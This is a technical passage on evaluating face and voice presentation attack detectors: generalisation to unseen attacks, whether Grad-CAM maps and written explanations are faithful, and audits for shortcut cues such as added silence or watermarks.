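Large pretrained models add another uncertainty because their original training data may have included images from the benchmarks. None of these face papers reports checking for this. A model trained on the images without labels wouldn't have learned which ones were attacks, but it might have learned features that suit those particular cameras and scenes. Many biometric datasets are available only on request, so web-scale collections are less likely to contain them in full, but they still might, since people repost datasets and print sample images in papers. The simplest precaution is to test on recordings made after the model's training data was collected.

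### Why these tests are still worth running

Similar attack types, tuning to the benchmark and exposure during pretraining all tend to make a detector look better than it is. If it still fails, the failure is hard to dismiss. The tests in this section have exposed many failures that ordinary tests within one dataset missed, and these objections don't make the ordinary tests more trustworthy.

The comparison by Gallin-Martel and colleagues shows this well because it covers many methods on one dataset. The first column gives ACERs for familiar types of attack. The second gives ACERs when either all the physical attacks or all the digital ones were missing from the real training data.

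| Method | Familiar types | Unseen class |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary | 1.1% | 43.0% |
| ResNet50 | 1.4% | 34.6% |
| CDCN | 1.4% | 34.3% |
| DINOv2 with registers | 3.4% | 18.6% |
| MoAE-CR | 0.4% | 15.1% |
| UAD+ | 0.4% | 9.8% |

A developer who saw only the first column would choose Auxiliary over DINOv2, even though Auxiliary does much worse on unseen attacks. They would also have no reason to prefer UAD+ to MoAE-CR without the results of the harder test.

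An operator can fix failures that come only from shifted scores by moving the threshold, but that would not have been enough in the tests by Jiang and colleagues. Their detector's average AUC was about 83% on both SiW-Mv2 and HQ-WMCA, so a randomly chosen attack scored as more genuine than a randomly chosen real face about one time in six.

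## Using explanation maps to check what the detector relies on

When a detector fails on a new attack type, its developer needs to find out what the detector was relying on. Error rates are little help because they measure how often its decisions are wrong, not what information it used to make them. In *Interpretable Biometrics* (2020), Sequeira, Silva and colleagues argue that testers should also examine explanation maps, which are images marking the regions that contributed most to a model's decision.

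Sequeira and colleagues' argument applies mainly to neural networks. A developer who designs the measurements by hand knows what information the detector receives, but a network learns its own features, which may be meaningless or specific to the training data. They give the example of an image classifier that recognised horses using a copyright tag in the bottom left corner of the photos. An explanation map that highlighted that corner would make a tester suspicious.

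### How Grad-CAM produces a map

Sequeira and colleagues used Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which works on convolutional networks. These networks pass an image through layers of filters. Each filter produces a grid of numbers whose values are high where the image contains the pattern the filter responds to.

Let *y* be the network's score for one class, such as "attack", and let *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) be the value of filter *k* in cell (*i*, *j*) of the grid. The gradient ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) measures how much the score would change if that value changed slightly. Grad-CAM gives each filter a weight equal to its average gradient over all *Z* cells:

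*w*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

It then adds up the weighted filters in each cell and sets negative totals to zero, so that the map shows only evidence in favour of the class:

*M*(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)).

The table uses an invented network with two filters and four cells. The average gradient is 0.5 for filter 1 and −0.2 for filter 2, so the top left cell gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 0 = 2.

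| Cell | Filter 1, value | Filter 1, gradient | Filter 2, value | Filter 2, gradient | Weighted sum | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 1 | 0.8 | 2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0.4 | 3 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Software stretches this small grid over the original image and colours it. In this study, the colours run from blue for low values to yellow for high ones. A tester would see a bright patch in the top left and might conclude that the detector relies on whatever is there.

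That conclusion could be wrong. The gradient of filter 1 in the top left cell is zero, so a small change in its value there would not affect the attack score. The cell is bright because Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the whole grid before applying them. This doesn't matter in a network that averages each filter's grid just before a simple final layer, because the gradient is then the same in every cell. But the network in this study has fully connected layers after the filters, which can treat each cell differently.

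The maps are also coarse. For a face image of 224 by 224 pixels, this network's last layer of filters produces a grid of 28 by 28 cells. Each cell depends on a patch of about 38 by 38 pixels, which spans a sixth of the image's width. A map can distinguish the mouth from the forehead, but not the dots of a printed photo from the skin pores next to them.

### The 2020 study

Sequeira and colleagues used ROSE-Youtu, a dataset of 3,497 videos of 20 people. They took a frame every five seconds and cropped it to the face, which gave 2,794 genuine frames and 7,324 attack frames. They kept five people for testing and used the other 15 for training and validation. The detector was a fairly simple network with four convolutional layers.

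They tested it in four ways:

- **Mixed:** training and testing on all seven attack types.
- **One-attack:** training and testing on a single type, with a separate model for each.
- **Unseen-attack:** training on six types and testing on the seventh.
- **Data swap:** training one-attack models with a particular person in the training set, then again with that person in the test set, and comparing the maps for the same images.

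The mixed test gave an EER of 4.90%, an APCER of 3.41% and a BPCER of 7.40%. The next table gives the results of the one-attack and unseen-attack tests. The APCER and BPCER values use a threshold of 0.5.

| Attack type | EER, one-attack | EER, unseen | APCER, one-attack | APCER, unseen | BPCER, one-attack | BPCER, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Printed photo, held still | 7.29% | 5.90% | 12.15% | 6.94% | 3.06% | 4.90% |
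| 2. Printed photo, moving | 3.62% | 5.55% | 6.67% | 3.00% | 1.35% | 10.65% |
| 3. Video on a Lenovo screen | 2.79% | 10.38% | 8.37% | 26.29% | 0.12% | 4.28% |
| 4. Video on a Mac screen | 12.66% | 25.34% | 30.38% | 45.73% | 1.84% | 3.92% |
| 5. Paper mask, uncut | 1.61% | 4.84% | 1.61% | 3.55% | 1.59% | 7.10% |
| 6. Paper mask, eyes and mouth cut out | 4.46% | 10.19% | 5.10% | 12.74% | 1.10% | 7.71% |
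| 7. Paper mask, upper face only | 0.73% | 15.49% | 5.23% | 34.31% | 0.00% | 7.71% |

APCER rose most for attack 7, from 5.23% to 34.31%, but fell for attack 1, from 12.15% to 6.94%. Sequeira and colleagues suggest that the model probably learned most of what it needed from the other attacks, and that it also benefited from having more data. Attack 1 also differed little from the training data, which still included the moving printed photos.

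The balance of the training data also changed. Genuine frames outnumber those of any single attack type by more than two to one, but are outnumbered by more than two to one when six types are combined. With a fixed threshold, a model trained mostly on attacks tends to classify more images as attacks. This could explain why BPCER rose in all seven cases, and why the moving photos had a lower APCER but a higher EER when they were unseen. It also makes the result for attack 7 more striking, because the change in balance should have reduced missed attacks.

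In the data swap, Sequeira and colleagues saw no relevant differences between the maps for correctly classified attacks when the person was in the training set and when they were not. They took this as a sign of robustness. However, one attack image was classified correctly when the person was in the training set and wrongly when the person was in the test set. When it was misclassified, its map resembled one for a genuine face, with the outline of the head and the area around the mouth highlighted.

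The comparison between one-attack and unseen-attack models worried the researchers more. Both kinds of model often classified the same image correctly but produced quite different maps, which they call "a serious red flag". Maps for genuine faces changed too, although the training data differed only in the attacks. The researchers concluded that the models had learned signs of particular attacks at the expense of signs that a living person was present.

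### What the maps added to the error rates

In the unseen-attack test, the detector missed 46% of videos on a Mac screen and 34% of the upper-face masks. A developer could learn this from the paper's table without seeing a map, which weakens Sequeira and colleagues' claim that the traditional metrics did not reveal overfitting while the maps revealed the models' limited ability to generalise.

The maps added information about the correct decisions. An error rate counts all of these the same, even if the detector used a shortcut to reach some of them. The maps also raised the possibility that how the detector recognized a genuine face depended on which attacks it had trained on. The error rates alone would not have suggested this, because the rise in BPCER could be due to the balance of the training data.

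Different maps are less clearly a bad sign. Attack 1 was among the types for which the maps differed, yet the model that had never trained on it had a lower EER than the model trained only on that attack. By the researchers' reasoning, the difference in maps should be a warning about the model that performed better.

A detector can recognize a printed photo by several cues, including the texture of the print, glare from the paper and a lack of depth. A detector trained only on printed-photo attacks might rely on texture, while one trained on masks and screens might rely on glare. Both cues are legitimate, but the two detectors' explanation maps would differ because the cues are strongest in different parts of the face.

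The study also lacks a baseline for how much maps differ between networks trained on identical data. Such networks can produce different maps because training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. Without that baseline, a reader can't tell how much of the variation came from changing the attack types. Sequeira and colleagues also judged the maps by eye and printed only a few examples. The same five researchers acknowledge in a companion paper, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Silva, Pinto and colleagues, 2020), that the assessment was only qualitative and lacked objectivity.

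### Four proposed properties of good maps

From these experiments, Sequeira and colleagues derived four properties that the maps of a robust detector should have. For each property, the table gives an example of a sound detector that lacks it and a poor detector that has it. The poor detector in the first three rows relies on the blue curtain from the earlier example, which hung behind most of the attacks but few of the genuine users.

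| Proposed property | How a sound detector could lack it | How a poor detector could have it |
|---|---|---|
| The map for an image stays similar when the image moves between the training and test sets | Retraining leads the detector to a different valid cue | It relies on the curtain both times |
| The map stays similar whether or not the training data included that attack type | It uses print texture after training on photos and glare after training on screens | The curtain hangs behind every type of attack |
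| Maps are similar for different images with the same predicted label | Masks and screens leave traces in different places | The curtain is highlighted in every attack |
| The map makes sense to a person, who would probably use the same evidence | It uses faint patterns that people can't see | It highlights the cheek but relies on file compression there |

The first three properties concern consistency, and a detector can be consistently wrong. Checking them might still reveal that a model has memorised its training images, if its maps change a lot when those images are moved to the test set. But a tester could usually detect memorisation more simply by comparing error rates on training and test data.

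Whether a map makes sense to a person is the most useful of the four for finding shortcuts. A bright patch on a curtain or copyright tag is easy to spot, and the tester can then change the cue to see whether it matters. However, many PAD systems, including this one, first crop the image to the face, which removes most of the background. The artefacts that remain, such as compression, sensor noise and colour balance, tend to affect the whole image. A detector that relies on compression will still produce a map with bright and dark areas. If the compression is most visible on smooth skin, the map may highlight the cheeks and forehead, which would look reasonable to a person.

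This is a problem for every map that marks only locations. A bright patch on the forehead could mean that the detector uses glare, skin texture, sharpness, colour or the noise of a particular camera. Only some of these would help against real attackers. Testers tend to interpret the map according to their own expectations, so someone who expects a good detector to examine the skin is likely to take a bright forehead as evidence that this one does.

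### Measuring how much maps differ

In the follow-up, *An exploratory study of interpretability for face presentation attack detection* (2021), Sequeira, Gonçalves and colleagues replaced some of the visual judgement with a measure of how much two maps differ. They multiplied each face image by its Grad-CAM map, so that only the highlighted parts stayed bright, then passed the result through FaceNet, a face recognition network, and recorded the features from its second-to-last layer. They measured the difference between two maps as the Euclidean distance between these features. Comparing pixels directly would have exaggerated small shifts in position.

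The maps varied more for one-attack models than for unseen-attack models, for both genuine faces and attacks. The researchers concluded that training on more attack types makes models more robust and better at generalising.

These distances are weak evidence for that, though it may well be true. Any two unseen-attack models share five of their six training attack types, while two one-attack models share none. Models trained on similar data should have similar maps even if they all generalise badly. The study didn't compare the models on a separate dataset, so it can't show that smaller distances go with fewer errors on new attacks.

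The available comparison by attack type isn't encouraging either. In the unseen-attack results for attack images, upper-face masks had distances at the high end, but videos on the Mac screen had the highest error rate. Masks with the eyes and mouth cut out had distances at the low end, but their error rate is uncertain. The 2021 paper swaps the labels of attacks 5 and 6 without swapping the results, so the unseen APCER for these masks could be 3.55% or 12.74%.

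The absolute distances are also hard to interpret. Comparing unseen-attack models with each other gave an average distance of 0.54 for genuine faces and 0.52 for attacks, with standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.14. The study doesn't report the average distance between models retrained on identical data. The choice of attack types would matter very little if that average were 0.50, but a great deal if it were 0.10.

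FaceNet may also be the wrong tool for comparing the maps. Its developers trained it to place images of the same person close together, which rewards it for ignoring differences in lighting and image quality. A presentation attack detector often has to rely on those differences. Two maps could therefore highlight different evidence of an attack and still be close together in FaceNet's measure because the same facial features remain visible.

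Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a ground truth for what a good explanation of a PAD decision looks like. They note that the same part of the face could be relevant to both an attack decision and a genuine one. A year later, Pan, Hoque and Deravi (2022), in *An Attention-Guided Framework for Explainable Biometric Presentation Attack Detection*, still found no commonly used way to measure the quality of visual explanations.

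Pan and colleagues went further and used Grad-CAM maps in training. They trained a second network to predict the maps, used its predictions to emphasise parts of each image, and then trained the detector again. They report that this improved detection. But if the first detector relies on a shortcut that the map can locate, the second round of training directs the retrained detector to the same part of the image.

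### Whether maps match what the model uses

An explanation map is faithful if the regions it marks are the ones that affect the model's decision. A faithful map may look implausible to a person because it shows the model relying on an absurd shortcut. A map that neatly outlines the edges of a mask may look convincing even if those edges had no effect on the decision.

Researchers have developed several ways to check whether an explanation map reflects what the model relies on. One is to replace the model's learned weights with random ones. If the map doesn't change, it can't reflect what the model learned. Another is the deletion test, in which the tester removes regions of the image, starting with those the map marks as most important, and records how quickly the model's score falls. If the map is faithful, removing regions in this order should reduce the score fastest.

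Deletion tests can mislead when the model is very confident. Suppose a detector converts an internal score *s* into the probability of an attack, 1/(1 + *e*^−*s*), and hiding one region lowers *s* by 4. If *s* starts at 1, the probability falls from 73% to 5%. If *s* starts at 9, the probability falls only from 99.99% to 99.3%, so the region looks unimportant even though hiding it lowers *s* by the same amount.

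Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, identified this problem in detectors of deepfake faces and instead used a measure based on ranking individual regions. Grad-CAM maps were more faithful for the kinds of deepfake that the detector recognised better, with a correlation of 0.94 between faithfulness and AUC. If the same is true of presentation attacks, maps will be least reliable for the attacks that a detector handles worst, which are the ones a developer most needs explained. Biswas tested deepfakes, not printed photos or masks, so this is a reason for caution rather than a measured property of PAD.

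Removing part of an image also creates an image unlike anything in the training data. A PAD model might process a grey square over someone's nose as it would part of a mask, so the attack score could rise even if the nose had not affected the original decision. As Biswas notes, earlier researchers argued that such removal tests are poorly suited to deepfake detectors and proposed an alternative based on adversarial changes to the image.

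A newer approach is to train the detector to produce faithful explanations. *EviDet* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-generated images, warns that attention maps, another common type of explanation, show where a model takes information from, not what drives its decision. Its detector produces a map of the evidence, which is tested during training by keeping or dropping the marked regions. This pushes the map towards the regions that the decision depends on. That is a better basis for an explanation than visual appeal, but the map still doesn't identify which property of the image matters in those regions.

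### Written explanations

Some detectors now produce written explanations of their decisions. Unlike a map that shows only a location, a sentence such as "the forehead has the flat glare of a screen" also names the feature. Depending on how the sentence was generated, it may or may not describe how the detector reached its decision.

Early systems added text explanations after the detector had made its decision. Pan and colleagues used ready-made templates to turn their results into text. VIMAL's *Explaining Face Presentation Attack Detection Using Natural Language* describes a language module that learned from explanations written by people. The detector stayed frozen while the module learned to turn the detector's decision and internal data into a sentence. Wrong explanations most often followed wrong decisions, which shows that the module's output depended on the decision. But the explanations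 it learned from describe what a person noticed in the image, and the detector may have used something else.

*Explaining Without Forgetting* (2026) examines this gap for deepfake videos. It adds a language model to existing detectors and reports how often the model's verdict matches the detector's. For three detectors, the verdicts matched on 95.0% to 99.4% of videos from the dataset of familiar forgeries, and on 87.7% to 99.0% of videos from unseen datasets. On the unseen datasets, the language model also repeated 82% to 98% of the detectors' mistakes. The paper states that this agreement does not establish that the language model's wording reflects the evidence the detector used.

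Recent face PAD systems often use a single multimodal model that takes an image and generates both a verdict and the reasons for it. Its output depends heavily on the texts it was trained on. For TAR-FAS, the detector discussed earlier, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write step-by-step investigations of about 16,000 images. They gave Gemini a hint about the type of attack at the start, along with small classifiers' estimates of how likely each processed image was to contain traces of an attack. They then checked that the text didn't reveal the hint or the estimates. The finished examples read as if the investigation led to the answer, although Gemini had the answer from the start.

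*FAS-R1* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used a similar process. One AI model wrote explanations constrained by the known labels, and a second checked that the explanations were consistent with those labels. This is a reasonable way to produce readable training text, but a model trained on it learns to justify a verdict and may not learn to reach the verdict by the reasoning it gives.

There is direct evidence that a model's written reasoning may not determine its answers. In *PA-FAS*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 800 examples that combined colour, depth and infrared images with written reasoning. When they randomly replaced the reasoning in the training examples with reasoning from other examples, accuracy barely changed. They call this a "reasoning shortcut", in which the model goes straight from the images to the answer and ignores the text. To discourage this, they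 shuffled the answers during training, and their full method had lower error than ordinary training. But lower error alone doesn't prove that the reasoning now determined the model's answers.

TAR-FAS offers some counterevidence. It gives a quick answer first and then examines the image with tools that zoom in or bring out edges, textures and frequency patterns. Its average HTER on 11 datasets was 10.6% with only the zoom tool and 7.5% with all the tools. Zhang and colleagues also show examples in which the final verdict reverses the first one. The tools therefore seem to provide useful information, but this doesn't show that a particular sentence about, say, an odd frequency pattern was the reason for a particular verdict.

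### Scoring explanations with another AI model

A common way to evaluate written explanations is to have other AI models grade them. Wang and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to score answers for correctness, visual relevance, coherence and clarity. FAS-R1 scored 4.79 and 4.70 out of 5, higher than the other systems compared. Readers would want all four qualities, but a fluent explanation invented after the decision could score just as well.

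Yu and Yu (2026), in *Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing*, used a judge during training as well. Their model generated eight responses to each image. In one example, several responses reached the same verdict by different reasoning, and some cited artefacts that weren't in the image. A reward based only on the verdict would score these responses equally. The judge, a larger model that was given both the image and the correct label, gave higher scores to reasoning that described evidence present in the image.

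The table gives the model's ACER with and without this judge. All versions were trained on CelebA-Spoof, not on the other two datasets.

| Training | CelebA-Spoof | LCC-FASD | MSU-MFSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written examples only | 3.3% | 28.8% | 43.1% |
| Plus rewards for verdict and format | 3.3% | 27.0% | 42.9% |
| Plus rewards for verdict, format and the judge's score | 3.5% | 27.3% | 40.9% |

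Training with the judge gave an error two percentage points lower on MSU-MFSD than the same training without it, but slightly higher on LCC-FASD. Three training runs with the judge gave errors between 40.4% and 42.7% on MSU-MFSD, so the benefit is uncertain. All three versions of the model had an ACER above 40% on MSU-MFSD, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. A model can evidently write detailed forensic reasoning even when it detects attacks on a dataset only slightly better than guessing would.

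The judge checks whether the text fits the image and supports the correct label. It has no access to the process that produced the verdict, so it can't distinguish a reason the model used from a true statement that the model added. Suppose a photo of a screen shows both a border and compression noise, and the model relies only on the noise. An explanation that mentions the border would be accurate, relevant and coherent, and would deserve a high score from the judge. The detector would still fail on a screen with a border but no compression noise.

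Written explanations are more useful as claims about the image than as accounts of how the detector reached its decision. If a detector rejects a customer and the explanation mentions a screen border on the left, staff can look for the border. If there isn't one, they have a good reason to review the decision. This check works whether or not the border influenced the detector. To find out what did, a developer has to change the evidence in the image and see whether the decision changes.

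## Changing one cue at a time to find shortcuts

A tester who suspects that a detector relies on a cue can change that cue and see whether the detector's decisions change. In the blue curtain example, the detector missed 10% of the test attacks, the ones with no curtain behind them. If the tester refilms the same attacks in front of a bare wall, the detector misses all of them. A detector that relied on the printer's texture would miss 20% of attacks with or without the curtain.

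The procedure has four steps:

1. Find a property that differs between the attacks and the genuine samples. An explanation map may suggest one.
2. Change that property in the test samples without disturbing the evidence of the attack.
3. Run the detector on the changed samples at its original threshold.
4. Compare the error rates with those on the original samples, separately for attacks and genuine samples.

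The threshold has to stay fixed because the EER can hide a shift in the scores, as it did in the new camera example.

Most experiments of this kind use speech, where researchers can add or remove a sound without recording anything again.

### Planting a cue on purpose

The MP3 experiment mentioned earlier comes from Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023), in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*. They altered one class in the training set and one in the test set of the synthetic speech part of ASVspoof 2019. They tried five alterations, all unrelated to whether a voice is real. Altering the same class in both sets creates a cue that helps the detector, while altering opposite classes creates one that misleads it.

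The table gives EERs for two detectors trained on data in which the researchers had altered the genuine recordings. One is a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), an older statistical method, and the other is a neural network called AASIST. The AASIST figures come from a follow-up by Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026), *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, because the 2023 paper prints identical figures for its two neural networks.

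| Alteration | GMM, genuine test files altered | GMM, fake test files altered | AASIST, genuine test files altered | AASIST, fake test files altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.9% | 36.0% |
| White noise | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| Loudness change | 7.6% | 8.4% | 2.2% | 7.8% |
| Pauses replaced with zeros | 2.4% | 81.7% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| μ-law coding (used in telephony) | 0.4% | 78.8% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

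Without any alteration, the EER was 7.9% for the GMM and about 1.6% for AASIST. The GMM's EER was 0% when MP3 compression was applied only to the real voices, but when the fakes were compressed instead, it scored almost every fake as more genuine than almost every real voice. A developer who saw only the 0% would think the GMM was perfect.

The μ-law coding identified the class perfectly in training but had little effect on AASIST, possibly because this version had trained on randomly distorted audio. A detector therefore doesn't always rely on a cue that is present in the data. The effect of a cue also depends on which class carries it. When the researchers put the zeros in the fake training files and the genuine test files, AASIST's EER was 27.1%, compared with 1.9% for the opposite arrangement.

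### Adding a control detector

A change to the test data can raise the error rate just by disturbing the signal. In *The Watermark Shortcut*, Müller and Debus (2026) trained a control to separate this effect from a shortcut. Their cue was PerTh, an inaudible watermark that some speech generators add so that software can later identify the audio as synthetic. They trained AASIST once on clean data, as the control, and once on the same data with PerTh in every fake, then tested both models on the 2019 test set. Even the control has a fairly high EER because they trimmed the silence at the ends of the recordings.

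| Watermarked test files | EER, clean training | EER, watermarked fakes in training |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes only | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| None | 13.8% | 31.2% |
| Genuine only | 16.4% | 74.6% |
| Both classes | 12.9% | 17.4% |

The control's EER changes by only a few points, so the watermark itself does little harm. At a fixed threshold, the detector trained on watermarked data missed 80% of unmarked fakes, compared with 37% for the control. It also flagged 58% of watermarked genuine recordings, compared with 0.3% for the control. That rate was the same whether or not the fakes were also watermarked, but the mild EER of 17.4% in the last row doesn't show this.

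Müller and Debus also tested a commercial detector. It flagged 4 of 100 genuine English clips as fake when they had no watermark and 13 when they had PerTh. The vendor confirmed that its training data included a lot of speech with PerTh. Two other watermarks raised the count to 10 and 7, though the rise from 4 to 7 could easily be chance. Removing PerTh from fakes made no difference because the detector caught nearly all of them either way, so a tester who altered only the fakes would have missed the problem.

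The remedy was to add a second copy of the training set with PerTh in every recording, genuine and fake, so that the watermark no longer predicted the class. The retrained detector had an EER of 14.4% on unmarked files, close to the control's 13.8%, and adding PerTh to genuine speech changed the detector's false alarm rate by less than one percentage point.

### A formal definition of a shortcut

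Researchers know that a cue they planted is an artefact, but in ordinary data they have to decide which cues are artefacts and which are real traces of an attack. Rubio and colleagues base their definition on a causal graph of how a recording is produced and how the detector classifies it. The table describes the graph in slightly simplified notation.

| Symbol | Meaning | Direct causes |
|---|---|---|
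| *M* | What produced the voice: a person or a particular synthesizer | – |
| *S* | The true class, genuine or fake | *M* |
| *Z* | Traces inherent to the synthesis | *M* |
| *D* | Side effects of the production process, such as unnatural silences | *M* |
| *E* | External effects, such as a phone line or codec | – |
| *X* | The recording | *Z*, *D*, *E* |
| *R* | The detector's internal representation of the recording | *X* |

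The detector makes its decision from *R*. Ideally, *R* would depend on the recording only through *Z*, so that once *Z* is known, *D* and *E* give no further information about *R*. In symbols, *R* ⊥ (*D*, *E*) | *Z*. A detector has a shortcut based on *D* if two conditions hold:

- **Association:** *D* and *S* are statistically dependent in the training data. This happens because *M* influences both and the data cover only a few synthesizers.
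- **Leakage:** *R* still depends on *D* when *Z* is held constant.

Domain shift, a change in external conditions between training and use, harms almost any detector, while removing a shortcut cue harms only the detectors that learned it. Rubio and colleagues found that telephone codecs harmed their detectors to a similar degree, while changes to silence affected some far more than others.

The leakage condition is broader than necessary for predicting errors, because a network could record the length of a silence in *R* and then give it no weight in the decision. Rubio and colleagues compared the internal representations of 2,000 recordings before and after adding non-speech. In some detectors, the representations shifted a lot and the two classes moved closer together, which they call "definitive proof" of leakage. But several seconds of added silence might have the same effect on a detector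 that had never trained on such recordings. A change in the detector's decisions is more direct evidence of a harmful shortcut.

### Finding cues to test

Testers can look for association without running a detector. In the comparison of acoustic properties described earlier, Rubio and colleagues measured how far apart genuine and fake speech were with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = *H*((*P* + *Q*)/2) − (*H*(*P*) + *H*(*Q*))/2,

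where *P* and *Q* are the two distributions and *H* is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. With entropy in bits, the result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The blue curtain, present in 90% of attacks and 5% of genuine recordings, has a divergence of 0.62. The printer texture, in 80% and 20%, has 0.28. The curtain is an artefact and the texture is real evidence, so a high divergence only identifies a property worth testing.

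In the 2019 data, the divergence for opening silence varied widely between synthesizers. For some, it differed so much from genuine speech that opening silence alone would have been enough to identify their fakes. In the 2021 test set, the divergence was much lower, partly because the organisers' processing had removed the opening silence from the genuine recordings. That processing would have reduced the separation even if the fakes had stayed the same, which is good evidence that the separation came from how the organisers prepared the data.

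Sahidullah and colleagues suggest training a "nuisance classifier" to predict the class from one suspect property, and hoping that it fails. They then check whether the main detector's scores correlate with the nuisance classifier's output. In the 2019 data, the scores correlated more strongly with the proportion of non-speech than with the estimated noise level. This is only a correlation, so the tester still has to change the property to find out whether it affects the detector's decision.

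### Thirteen changes to voice recordings

Rubio and colleagues made thirteen changes to the test recordings, first to the fakes only and then to both classes.

| Property | Changes |
|---|---|
| Non-speech | Four seconds of digital silence or white noise, added at the start or the end |
| Spectrum | Removal of 0–2, 2–5 or 5–8 kHz, or downsampling to 8 kHz |
| Energy | Background noise at three levels, or one of two peak volumes |

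Adding silence is a cleaner test than trimming it because it keeps the whole original recording. Results from removing part of the spectrum are harder to interpret because the removed part may contain traces of the synthesis.

They tested five versions of one detector, which feeds the output of a large pretrained speech model into a smaller classifier. "RB" versions were trained with RawBoost, a method that adds random distortions to the audio. "DA" versions were trained with a wider range of alterations, including trimmed silence. Versions labeled "19" were trained on data from ASVspoof 2019, and those labeled "24" were trained on data from both ASVspoof 2019 and ASVspoof 5. An asterisk marks versions whose pretrained part stayed frozen during training.

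The main results are for the 2019 test set. Rubio and colleagues describe its 13 synthesis systems as unseen, but according to the organisers' paper, *ASVspoof 2019* (2019), two of them were also in the training data.

### Relative and absolute cost

Rubio and colleagues measured errors with a detection cost function. For ASVspoof 5, Wang and colleagues define it as

cost = *β* × BPCER + APCER, with *β* = (*C*₁ ÷ *C*₂) × (1 − *π*) ÷ *π*,

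where *C*₁ is the cost of rejecting a genuine speaker, *C*₂ is the cost of accepting a fake and *π* is the assumed share of fakes. With *C*₁ = 1, *C*₂ = 10 and *π* = 5%, *β* is 1.9. Accepting everyone then costs 1 and rejecting everyone costs 1.9. Rubio and colleagues use the parameters of the 2019 challenge without listing them, so *β* may differ in their results.

They chose the threshold that gave the lowest cost on the unaltered test set, then kept it fixed. This relies on the test labels but still allows a before-and-after comparison. Their main measure is the relative change,

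*δ* = (cost after − cost before) ÷ cost before.

The table gives the results of adding four seconds of digital silence to the start of the fakes only. The last two columns are calculated from the published starting costs and relative changes.

| Detector | Cost before | Relative change | Added cost | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RB-19* | 0.109 | +1.43 | +0.156 | 0.265 |
| RB-19 | 0.004 | +63.73 | +0.255 | 0.259 |
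| DA-19 | 0.203 | +0.49 | +0.099 | 0.302 |
| RB-24 | 0.006 | +15.60 | +0.094 | 0.100 |
| DA-24 | 0.261 | −0.22 | −0.057 | 0.204 |

RB-19's relative change is about 45 times that of RB-19*, but the two detectors end up with almost the same cost. Rounding alone could reverse their order. RB-19's starting cost, printed as 0.004, could be from 0.0035 to 0.0045, which puts its final cost between 0.23 and 0.29.

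Because the genuine recordings and the threshold didn't change, all of the added cost comes from fakes that the detector now accepts. If APCER has a weight of 1, as in the formula above, the share of fakes accepted rises by about 25 percentage points for RB-19 and about 16 for RB-19*. RB-19 is still more sensitive, but by a factor of 1.6 rather than 45. RB-19's relative change is so large mainly because it made hardly any errors to begin with.

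The same problem affects a comparison between datasets. When the researchers added white noise instead of silence to the start of the fakes, RB-19's relative change was +65.95 on the 2019 test set and +0.67 on the 2021 one. Rubio and colleagues take this drop as a sign that the 2021 data had largely neutralised the shortcut. But the starting cost was 0.302 on the 2021 data, so a relative change of +0.67 still added about 0.20, compared with about 0.26 on the 2019 data.

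Their table doesn't support their other conclusion, that the DA detectors are "fully decoupled" from the non-speech cue. Adding non-speech to the fakes raised DA-19's cost to between 0.28 and 0.30, slightly above RB-19's highest figure. DA-24 got better at detecting fakes with added non-speech, but when the genuine recordings had it too, its cost rose to between 0.52 and 0.91. The added non-speech evidently pushed DA-24's scores for both genuine and fake recordings towards fake, so it still affected the decisions.

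RB-24 had the lowest cost of the five detectors after each of the four non-speech changes to the fakes. Its highest cost after these changes was about 0.12, less than half of DA-24's cost on unaltered recordings. A buyer choosing between these two and worried about attackers who add silence should prefer RB-24, even though its cost changed much more in relative terms.

The results are still good evidence that RB-19 uses a silence shortcut. Genuine speech in the 2019 data tended to have longer silences, and adding silence made fakes pass as genuine, as expected if RB-19 treats longer silences as a sign of genuine speech. It is less clear how much trimming during training helped, because the DA versions also trained with added echo, background noise and codecs. Müller and Debus's two detectors differed only in the watermark, so comparing them isolates the cause much better.

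### Equivalent audits for faces

Researchers can apply the same method to face data, although visual cues are usually harder to add or remove cleanly than silence. Sahidullah and colleagues suggest changing an image's colour, intensity or background. The table outlines how a tester might examine four likely artefacts in a face dataset.

| Suspected cue | Change | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Film attacks and genuine users in the same rooms | The lighting on the face also changes |
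| Resolution | Reduce all faces to the same number of pixels | The dots of a printed photo disappear |
| Compression | Save genuine images with the settings used for attacks | Compressing an image twice leaves extra traces |
| Colour balance | Give both classes the same average colour | Unnatural ink or screen colours are real evidence |

It is often safest to start by adding the suspected cue to genuine images, because they contain no attack evidence that the change could destroy. Suppose a detector flags 10 of 500 genuine images as attacks, but flags 110 after the tester saves them with the compression settings used for the attack images. The tester should then save the original 500 with different settings that reduce quality equally but occur in neither class. If the detector now flags 15, it probably associates the attack images' settings with attacks. If it flags about 110 again, it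 may just handle compressed images badly.

To change the background, filming again is better than editing the image, because pasting a person into another image leaves edges that may affect the detector's result. The tester needs footage of both attacks and genuine users, each with and without the curtain. If the software crops the image to the face before passing it to the detector, changing the background should make little difference, and testing compression and resolution is more useful.

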